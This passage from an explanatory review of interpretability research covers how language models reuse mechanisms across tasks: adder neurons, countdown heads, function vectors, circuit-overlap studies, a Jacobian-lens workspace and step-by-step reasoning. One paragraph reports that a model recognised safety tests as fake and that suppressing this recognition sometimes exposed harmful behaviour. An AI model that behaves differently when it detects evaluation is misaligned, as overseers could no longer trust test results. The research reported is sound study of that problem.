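The neurons also partly explain how a model could do the multiplication needed to add angles. In Llama's MLP blocks, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that depended mainly on the starting time and another that depended mainly on the hours to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this lets the model combine the two quantities. The explanation doesn't yet cover the simplest case, plain addition, where both sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

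### Steering the sum

If the model uses these dials, researchers should be able to change its answer by turning them. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the dials using only plain additions, then used the probes' directions to alter the model's activity on the other tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, which is at 252° on the ten-position dial. Turning that dial to 216°, the position for 6, and adjusting the other dials to match should change the answer from July to June.

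Averaged over all prompts, most of the probability moved to the intended answers in all four tasks. Since the probes were not trained on months or weekdays, this is good evidence that the tasks share a representation. But the intervention had to be very strong, with each new position placed ten times as far from the centre of its dial as the model's own activity. The researchers take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation.

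The averages also hide failures on individual prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The month targets ran only from 1 to 12, so the steering experiment didn't test the conversion from 14 to February. The evidence for that conversion comes from the transfers between tasks.

Weekdays fit the account less well. Transfers between weekdays and addition matched the predictions only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

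The model uses the adder in many tasks but is still unreliable at problems that need it. When the researchers reworded the question about months as one about when a pregnant woman will give birth, accuracy fell from 81% to 19%. The model also did badly on explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", which need the same sum and conversion as the question about August. The study covers only one model and only forward steps in time, and it doesn't explain how the model converts sums to months.

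### Counting down to an end point

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They found a mechanism for one narrow task, then searched ordinary text for other uses of that mechanism.

The task was to follow instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct nearly always hits the exact length for targets of up to ten words, and its median error is under four words when the target is 24. To do this, it has to track how many words remain.

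The researchers paired instructions that differed only in the target length, for example 10 and 15 words, and kept pairs for which the model's first nine words were the same. They cut off the longer sentence after its ninth word and copied in activity from the shorter instruction, at the token "-word" that follows the number. If that activity carries the target length, the model should now be more likely to end the sentence, and the score of "telescope" should jump. The score rose sharply when they copied activity at layers from about 4 to 18. Copying after layer 18 had almost no effect, so the model must have passed the length to later positions by then.

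Only three attention heads in layer 18 carried a noticeable amount of information from that token to the words that followed. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third at the end. Their combined output grew steadily and peaked just before the target length, whatever that length was. Dunefsky and colleagues, who call them *countdown heads*, identified them by the size of their output rather than by switching them off. The evidence that the model needs these three heads to use the target length is therefore weaker than the evidence that the target length matters.

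The model can also infer a length that the prompt doesn't state. In another experiment, the researchers gave it two random strings of equal length, either 30, 40 or 50 characters, and checked where it predicted a third would end. They then replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model now predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, and it was nearly as accurate as when the prompt contained the shorter strings.

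To find out whether the model stores stated and inferred lengths in the same form, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the activity that the countdown heads read in sentence instructions, random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind whose activity was most similar. The matched lengths fell close to a straight line (r² between 0.93 and 0.97), so a simple conversion between units accounted for most of the variation. The researchers only observed this similarity and did not copy a length from a DNA sequence into a sentence instruction, the equivalent of moving 14 from addition to months.

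They also examined how the heads compare the current position with the target. The activity for target lengths and the activity for current positions lie along similar curves, which line up so that the match is closest when the position reaches the target. One of the three heads departs slightly from this pattern. In 2025, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic had found the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to decide when to break a line in fixed-width text. Two models from different companies may therefore have learned the same solution, although the match is in the shapes of their representations, not in individual parts.

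### Searching ordinary text for more uses

Dunefsky and colleagues averaged the attention output of layer 18 at a fixed distance, such as two words, from the end of the planned sentences, and subtracted the average at all other distances. The resulting direction should be prominent wherever the model is about to reach an end point. They searched for it in 10,000 samples from a large text collection and 5,000 chat conversations, none labelled by task.

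The direction was prominent near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables, tweets quoted in news articles, and SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters. It also appeared when a chatbot wrote a set number of coin tosses, rounded a number to a given number of digits, or composed a haiku. In most of these cases the model had to infer the length from the context.

Evaluators could use this kind of search to find tasks they hadn't thought to test. But another language model summarised the matches and the researchers then picked examples they found interesting, so we can't tell from the list how often the direction appears for unrelated reasons. The direction also comes from the output of the whole attention layer, which other heads could influence. For most of the examples, no experiment confirms that the countdown heads affect what the model writes. The DNA sequences are the best-supported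 case, because they prompted the experiments on repeated strings.

### Choosing which operation to run

The adder and the countdown mechanism each perform one operation in many settings. Neither determines that a question about a due date requires addition, or that writing a haiku requires counting syllables. A model that handles new problems well also needs some way to choose which operation to use.

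The best-known candidate is the *function vector*, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late" after inferring that the task is to give opposites.

To find where the model represents the task, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then gave one attention head at a time its average activity from proper examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the ten strongest heads of 448. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

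v(t) = average output of head 1 on task t + … + average output of head 10 on task t

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network made the model perform the task without any useful examples. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, plurals and translation into French, using only words that the model gets right when given ten proper examples.

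| Model | No examples | With the vector | Shuffled examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites, and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to trigger a computation in later layers rather than supply the answer.

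A general selector should also be able to combine operations. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three simpler ones:

last capital = copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item

With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the full task. The same method failed for translating the last word into French (6%, compared with 45% with ten examples) and for giving its opposite (7%, compared with 25%). The researchers say that function vectors do not yet fully explain in-context learning.

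Later work makes a single selector less likely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, cite evidence that models rely on mostly different heads when the prompt states the task as an instruction. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only when taken from the tokens just before an answer, and that they failed to trigger tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some of the candidate heads in three Pythia models work against the right answer. Removing these heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but they could help on another task.

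Yang and colleagues looked for a mechanism that instructions and examples share. Using the logit lens, they found attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output favours words that describe the task, such as "cities" when the model has to name a capital. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. One head's output changes with the task, favouring "cities" for naming capitals and "companies" for naming a product's maker.

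These heads help explain some mistakes. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, and prompts like this one activated the heads for "country" more strongly and those for "maker" less. Strengthening the heads for the right task corrected some of the wrong answers.

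Activating these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues consider the heads only part of how the model represents tasks. The model often used different heads for unrelated tasks. Because the method searches for words that describe a task, it can find only tasks that have a simple name.

All of these experiments identify how a model represents a task once it has selected one, and the tasks are mostly simple relations common in ordinary text. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes retrieving a task learned in training from inferring one outside it, and links the two to nearly perpendicular sets of directions in a trained transformer. If large models are divided in the same way, function vectors for capitals and opposites may belong to retrieval, and a model could have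 effective ones but still be unable to work out what an unfamiliar problem requires.

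## Searches over many tasks at once

In the studies of the adder and the countdown heads, researchers started from one task and then looked for others that use the same mechanism. Researchers can also start from many tasks, find a circuit for each, and compare the circuits. If a model had a single mechanism for reasoning, it should appear in the circuits for reasoning tasks that otherwise have little in common, and disabling it should worsen performance on all of those tasks.

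Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons. The larger one found that unrelated tasks depend on mostly different neurons, while the other found that they depend on many of the same components. Both can be true of one network, since all the tasks might depend on the same MLP block but on different neurons within it.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took their design from neuroscience. The human brain has largely separate networks for language, for reasoning about other people's minds, for reasoning about physical objects, and for formal problems such as maths and logic. They assigned 46 tasks to these four domains:

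| Domain | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Choosing the verb form that fits "the keys" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Arithmetic (9 tasks), logic (4), code and algorithms (7) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Whether a rubber duck floats |
| Social reasoning | 9 | How someone feels after winning a competition |

They studied six open models from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama), with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They paired each problem with an altered version that had a different answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They kept only the pairs for which the model got both versions right, and dropped a task if fewer than 60% of its pairs remained.

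Han and colleagues then used attribution patching to score every neuron on each task. A neuron scores highly on subtraction only if its activity changes when 132 becomes 130 and that change affects the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

The circuit overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain, which means they shared roughly 23% of their top neurons. For two tasks from different domains, the overlap averaged 3.0%, or about 6% of their top neurons. The difference appeared in all six models. When the researchers sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

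They also tested whether the neurons matter. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons for a different task and gave them the activity they would have had on the altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. (The paper's breakdown by model gives slightly different averages, 23.5 and 2.7.) The table shows the results for each domain's neurons:

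| Domain | Overlap within it | Overlap with other domains | Drop on its other tasks | Drop on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

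These drops make the neurons look more necessary than they are, because the intervention feeds the model misleading information. When the researchers fixed the formal neurons of Qwen2.5-32B at their average activity instead, accuracy on other formal tasks fell by only 8.0 points, compared with 32.9 points with the misleading intervention. For physical reasoning, the drops were 1.8 and 14.9 points. The domains were still distinct, but the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons.

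Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could have produced the groups. Han and colleagues tested this by trying to recover the domains from the prompts alone, using four measures of similarity. The best measure scored 0.39, half the score obtained from the neurons. After they adjusted for that measure, tasks in the same domain still overlapped more, but the effect was about a third as large as with the other three adjustments. Similar wording may therefore explain a good part of the pattern, but not all of it.

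Another check used GPT-2-small, which got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but for less than 10% in each of the other domains. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This is decent evidence that the test materials don't create the pattern by themselves. But GPT-2-small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so the difference could have causes other than its failure at the tasks.

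The format of the answers may also matter. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question and one of two labels, such as "floats" or "sinks", as the answer. The researchers scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, where neurons that prepare a particular kind of answer are likely to stand out.

### Is formal reasoning a general ability or a domain?

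The formal group is the study's best candidate for a general reasoner. Its neurons had the largest effect on other tasks in their domain, which includes addition, syllogisms, sorting numbers and predicting the output of Python programs. The adder in Llama-3.1-8B covers a much narrower range of tasks.

However, a model also has to reason outside formal problems, for example to predict that a glass lampshade will break on a tile floor, or to work out what someone believes from what they have seen. If the formal neurons were a general reasoner, giving them misleading activity should have greatly reduced accuracy on those tasks too, but accuracy in the other domains fell by only 3.0 points. The neurons are therefore better described as specific to the formal domain.

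Even among formal tasks, the evidence for one shared mechanism is limited. Two formal tasks share only about a quarter of their top neurons on average. Of the 190 pairs of formal tasks, 63 pair two arithmetic tasks, two logic tasks or two code tasks. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks differ only in the operations, how many numbers there are, and whether the problem uses symbols or words. High overlap between such similar tasks raises the average without showing that arithmetic and logic have much in common. However, Han and colleagues report that maths and code share substantially more neurons than maths and physical reasoning do.

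Three of the four logic tasks have a further problem, because their altered versions keep the premises and change only the question, from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" A neuron that works out what follows from the premises could have the same activity in both versions, and it would then score zero however much the model's answer depended on it. The neurons that score highly may process the words "right" and "wrong" rather than the inference.

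The same feature of the method could hide a general mechanism in any domain. Neurons that detect that a problem has several steps, or that keep track of what answer is required, might respond identically to "132 − 129" and "130 − 129", so the method would never include them in a circuit. The study also left out attention heads, which carry the task information in function vectors. Its results are good evidence against a common set of neurons that handles the changing details of every problem, but much weaker evidence against a common mechanism that organises the problem-solving.

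### The search for a multiple-demand network

Neuroscientists call the brain network that handles formal problems the *multiple-demand network*, because it becomes more active on many kinds of harder tasks, including spatial and verbal ones. A true counterpart in a language model would respond to difficulty in any domain. Han and colleagues didn't test for this, because they chose their tasks by domain rather than difficulty.

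AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tested part of it earlier, in *The LLM Language Network* (2025), by adapting an experiment that neuroscientists use to find the network in a person's brain. They gave ten models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, hard and easy arithmetic problems written in words, then picked out the 1% of units whose activity rose most on the hard problems. A unit here is a single number in the residual stream after a layer, not a neuron inside an MLP block.

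Next, they removed those units and tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice maths questions at five levels of difficulty. If the units formed a multiple-demand network, removing them should hurt performance more as the questions get harder, and more than removing random units would. This pattern appeared in three of the ten models (Llama-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct) and was weaker or absent in the others. A similar search for units that handle reasoning about other minds succeeded in four of ten models, while a search for language units succeeded in all ten.

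The failures don't show that the other seven models lack such a network. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that they used one benchmark, relatively small models and a fixed cut-off of 1%. The method also selects units by how active they are, not by how much they affect the answer, so it may select units that respond to another difference between hard and easy sums, such as the size of the numbers.

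The three successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers used maths problems both to find the units and to test them. Even a clear result would only identify units for difficult maths. To show that the units serve many demands, researchers would have to find them using arithmetic problems and then show that removing them harms performance on hard problems about, say, spatial layouts or people's motives.

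AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that removing the language units left models unable to do any task presented in words. In Han and colleagues' study, disrupting the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point. The two studies used "language" to mean different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, which could include anything a model needs for reading. Han and colleagues mostly selected neurons that respond to a small grammatical change, such as "key" becoming "keys". Whether reasoning is separate from language in these models depends on which meaning is used.

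### Components that recur and neurons that don't

Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit is a stable description of a task. They used two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, each with at most 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

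For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this for components and again for neurons, using two methods to compute the scores. EAP-IG refines attribution patching by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) computes the gradient with modified rules meant to bring the scores closer to the results of real patching.

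The table shows how much of a typical example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, and how specific the circuits are to their tasks. A specificity of 0 means that removing other tasks' circuits does as much damage as removing the task's own.

| Unit and method | Share that recurs (median) | Specificity (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
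| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Much the same components appear in the circuits for different addition problems, but they also appear in the circuit for a science question. The neurons are far more specific to the task, but most of those that matter for one addition problem matter for fewer than half of the others.

The small number of MLP blocks partly explains the result for components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and each example's circuit can hold about 24 components. With EAP-IG, nearly all of those were MLP blocks. Any two circuits therefore had to overlap heavily, and removing either one removed most of the model's MLP blocks. That would ruin performance on almost any task, whether or not the tasks share a way of reasoning.

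In the Llama models, the circuits can differ more from task to task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits under EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One of the heads directed about three quarters of its attention to the marker that opens every text, which suggests that it does routine work. Another attended heavily to the tokens that carried the task's content, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in the addition task, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in the name task.

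A head that fetches the relevant words in any task is a plausible part of a general ability, but adding numbers takes more than fetching them. Li and Subramani recorded where the heads attend but didn't test what each one contributes, and they didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks. They call their findings preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery.

They found that component circuits overlap substantially even for addition and science questions. A high overlap, such as the 78% between the name and colour circuits in GPT-2 Medium, is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm.

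Addition was the exception among the component circuits. Li and Subramani removed the components that appeared in every example of addition and in no other task's circuit. The model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For most of the other tasks, removing the components exclusive to the task's circuit reduced accuracy elsewhere about as much as on the task itself.

Parts that recur across examples may also have little to do with solving the problem. In the name task, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated a similar result in Gemma 2 2B, using features like those in Anthropic's attribution graphs. Removing the 256 recurring features left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing the most important features for each sentence instead reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude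 that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary from sentence to sentence. A search for parts common to many examples could therefore find the ones that encode the test's format and miss the ones that produce the ability.

Results were otherwise similar when using features instead of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 17.3% of a feature circuit recurred, compared with 9.4% of a neuron circuit, and the two kinds of circuit were about equally specific.

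### How much the method decides

Li and Subramani's two methods disagree, which is their most awkward result for anyone who wants to locate a capability. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

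For components, there is some reason to prefer EAP-IG. Removing its circuits made the models lose 56% more of their normal accuracy than removing random components of the same types did, compared with only 11% more for RelP. But for neurons the figures were almost equal, at 49% and 50%, even though the two methods selected largely different neurons, with an overlap of just 0.16. Perhaps each task depends on many more neurons than either method selects, in which case neither set is *the* circuit for addition.

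Han and colleagues used a single method to choose their neurons, and a different method would probably have given them different ones. Their main conclusion might still have held, because Li and Subramani found neuron circuits to be specific under both methods they used. The separation between unrelated tasks is therefore better established than the identity of the neurons that produce it.

The two studies agree on that separation. In Li and Subramani's models, the only tasks whose neuron circuits overlapped by more than 0.19 were the easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark. The studies agree less on whether formal tasks belong together. Addition and Boolean logic would both be in Han and colleagues' formal domain, yet Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between the two tasks' neuron circuits, as with most other pairs. Boolean logic is a poor test, though,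 because four of the five models got only 57% to 72% right on a task with two possible answers, and removing its circuit made little difference.

The low recurrence of neurons seems harder to reconcile with Han and colleagues' results, since a task can hardly have characteristic neurons if they change with every example. But the two studies selected neurons differently. Li and Subramani's 10% is more than 20,000 neurons for each example, of which around a thousand recur. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task and kept the top 0.1%, so they may have selected mostly from the small set that recurs and left out a much larger set that varies. However, they didn't check how often their neurons recur, so some could have been selected because of very high scores on a few examples.

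The cut-off also influences how modular a model looks. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with stricter and looser ones:

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but that explains only part of the trend. Two random sets that each contained 5% of the neurons would overlap by about 2.6%, well below 10.2%. Disrupting larger sets also reduces accuracy more in other domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on tasks from other domains fell by 16.6 points when the researchers disrupted 5% of the neurons, and by 2.0 points when they disrupted 0.1%.

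Han and colleagues infer that the most important neurons are specialists and that the weaker ones dilute the pattern. For anyone looking for a general mechanism, the weaker ones are at least as interesting. A neuron that contributed a little to every task might never be in the top 0.1% for any of them, so a strict cut-off favours specialists. Even with that cut-off, the overlap between domains is 3.0%, about 60 times the 0.05% expected for random sets of the same size. That is roughly 75 to 150 shared neurons for a typical pair of unrelated tasks. Counting them can't show whether they belong to a general mechanism or do routine work.

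The choice of tasks affects the result in a similar way. Under RelP, the component circuits for the colour question and the science questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86. The colour question requires little of the knowledge that the science questions do, but all of them have lettered options. Researchers who included several multiple-choice tests could easily mistake a mechanism that chooses letters for one that reasons. To avoid this, they would need to present the same reasoning problem in several formats and different problems in the same format.

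### A shared channel for concepts

Even if a model uses different neurons to reason about different things, those neurons may exchange their results in a common form. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have such a form. They borrow the idea from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation. In this theory, information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a shared workspace that many of the processors can read.

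To look for something similar, they developed a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final state of the network, both at the same position and at all later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix for each layer:

J = average of (change in a final state ÷ change in the state at this layer)

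The J-lens multiplies the model's current state by J and then applies the model's normal final step, which produces a ranked list of words. This works in some earlier layers where the logit lens fails. Because the J-lens averages over many contexts and future positions, it picks out words the model could say at some point, whether or not it is about to say them.

As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other examples, the J-lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

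Only a few such words are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of them. They report that when they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also found that the J-space plays this role only in a middle range of layers, and that its directions connect to the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, as one would expect if many circuits wrote to it and read from it.

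A training experiment supports the link between what a model could say and how it reasons. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained this directly. Removing the representations that training had added to the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

This is fairly strong evidence for a common channel, but it doesn't show that the reasoning happens there. Suppose that when Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August", the sum of 14 has to pass through a shared channel to reach the mechanism that converts it to February. Blocking the channel would ruin the answer even if the adder and the conversion mechanism were both intact. This could also be why complex reasoning is lost without the J-space.

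Separate domains could also share a common channel. Neurons for physical problems and neurons for social ones could both write their conclusions to the J-space but have nothing else in common. Han and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because they compared neurons, not the directions in the residual stream that the neurons write to.

Such a channel could still help a model generalise. If every mechanism reads and writes the same format, one mechanism's output can become another's input, including in combinations that never occurred in training. How well this works would depend on which mechanisms the model has and whether it uses the right ones in the right order. The J-lens doesn't show either of these directly.

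Gurnee and colleagues point out limits to the comparison with the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and the sharing they observed takes place in a single forward pass, without the feedback loops that the theory describes. They also consider the J-lens imperfect and incomplete. Its basic version can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss results that a model stores in another form, such as positions on the dials it uses for addition. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the work was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions.

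The J-lens can show evaluators things that a model's answers do not. In some safety tests it displayed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had detected that the test was artificial. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. These results help evaluators learn what a model has detected and how it tends to act, but they are much less informative about ability. For example, the lens may display "bug" while a model reads a program, whether or not the model can fix the bug.

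## Reasoning spread over many written steps

Most of the experiments so far examined a single forward pass, in which the model has to answer at once. The strongest current models instead write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and this text serves as a memory between forward passes. A model with only narrow rules in each pass may therefore still carry out a general procedure by applying those rules repeatedly to what it has written.

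### Column addition from one-digit steps

A model that adds 347 and 285 by writing out column addition needs only one kind of calculation. For each column, it adds the two digits and the carry, then writes down the last digit of the total and the new carry.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 and 8 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
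| Hundreds | 3 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The answer is 632. Each row uses one entry from a table of 200 (10 digits × 10 digits × 2 possible carries), which a model could memorise. The same 200 entries are enough for all 810,000 additions of two three-digit numbers, and for additions of 30-digit numbers that the model had never seen. Together with a rule for moving one column to the left and stopping at the end, they form a general algorithm, even though each step is only a lookup.

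Unlike one-token arithmetic, this method gives every column its own forward passes, but errors accumulate across the steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step solution is right 97% of the time and a 50-step solution only about 60%.

### Why the results have to be on the page

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. If the next token depends only on the last few tokens, a model has to learn only the possible moves from one short stretch of text to the next, and there can be vastly fewer of these moves than complete solutions. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to cover most solutions grows at most in proportion to the number of moves. In their synthetic tasks, some transformers saw as little as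 one hundred-billionth of the possible solutions in training, yet gave a reasonable probability to more than 95% of them.

They also trained a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122, with different amounts of written work:

| What the model wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 56.4% |
| Each operation ("subtract 10 from both sides") | 58.7% |
| Each operation and the resulting equation | 97.3% |

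The gain came from writing the new equation after each operation, as people write the carry in column addition. Naming the operations hardly helped. When Nadgir and colleagues pasted in an equation from another problem, the model that wrote every equation tended to ignore its earlier work and solve the pasted one. This is good evidence that it was working from the latest line.

That dependence also made the model fragile. When the researchers replaced operations at random 30% of the time, it gave 190 correct answers, while the model that only named operations gave 428. Its accuracy also fell sharply on problems that needed more than 12 operations, the maximum in its training data. Column addition has no such limit in principle, so the model had learned something less general than the procedure it was imitating.

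Large models also seem to work from recent text, at least on some problems. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B attend only to the question and its most recent tokens. With 70 recent tokens, it kept 75% of its normal accuracy on school maths problems, though its correct solutions were about 1,000 tokens long. On competition problems, it needed 400 recent tokens for solutions of about 4,000. The restriction is probably not strict, because a recent token's internal state can carry information from earlier tokens that are now outside the window.

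### The shift-cipher study

In an earlier study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tried to work out from answers alone what models do when they write out their steps. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, for example, CAT becomes FDW.

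The shift-cipher task separates difficulty from familiarity, because a shift of 13 takes the most steps to undo but is by far the most common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers. A model that relied on memorisation should therefore do best at 13. If it counted through the alphabet and made occasional mistakes, it should do worse the further it had to count. If it favoured probable text, it should correctly produce "mariner" more often than a nonsense string like "xcbrouw".

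GPT-4 showed all three patterns. It decoded almost nothing at most shifts when it had to answer at once, but its accuracy averaged 32% when it wrote out one letter at a time. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25, which is the same as shifting one place the other way. Accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

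The written letters mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, the steps no longer helped. But the final answer didn't always follow from the letters. For common words with a shift of 13, GPT-4 gave the right word after a wrong series of letters in 55 of 100 cases, perhaps because it could also reach the answer from memory.

Readers disagreed about why accuracy declined from a shift of 1 to a shift of 12. Some saw the decline as a sign of a noisy general procedure, since a bag of heuristics should do best on common shifts rather than short ones. Sceptics replied that a model would produce the same curve if it had a set of rules that each move a letter one place and could chain only a few of them.

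This was partly a dispute about words. "Replace each letter with the next one" is a narrow rule, but a model that could apply it any number of times would have a general algorithm. The important question is how reliably the model continues the chain of steps, and accuracy scores alone can't show why the chain breaks. Prabhakar and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal workings, and all the models they tested are now old.

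### Where long chains break

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. They chose seven tasks that they could lengthen without changing the skill involved: tracking a coin through a list of flips, joining the last letters of words, multiplying long numbers, adding and subtracting many numbers, counting objects, and following two short computer programs. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and the smaller Phi-3.

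Accuracy usually fell as problems got longer, and one or two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the drop. In the coin task, the model must restate each event, such as "Matthew doesn't flip the coin", and then give the coin's new state. With 50 events, Qwen2.5 was right 46.2% of the time, and 78.6% of its errors began with the wrong name. It seems to have lost its place in the list rather than misapplied the rule for a flip. In the longest multiplications, 96.3% of its errors came from picking the wrong digit or shifting a partial product by the wrong number of places. Mistakes in the one-digit products were rare.

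This isn't true of every model and task. In one of the programming tasks, Llama3-8B mostly got the individual calculations wrong. But in Qwen2.5 the narrow rules usually worked, and the model failed to find the right thing to apply them to.

Li and colleagues then compared cases where Qwen2.5 named the right person with cases where it named the wrong one. The late attention heads that write the answer carried both names. In the failures, the wrong name ranked about second or third on average in the logit lens output of two of these heads, and the right name ranked about fourth. Earlier heads formed almost separate groups, some supporting correct predictions and others supporting errors. Switching off a single head that supported errors could raise the average probability of the right name by about 0.6.

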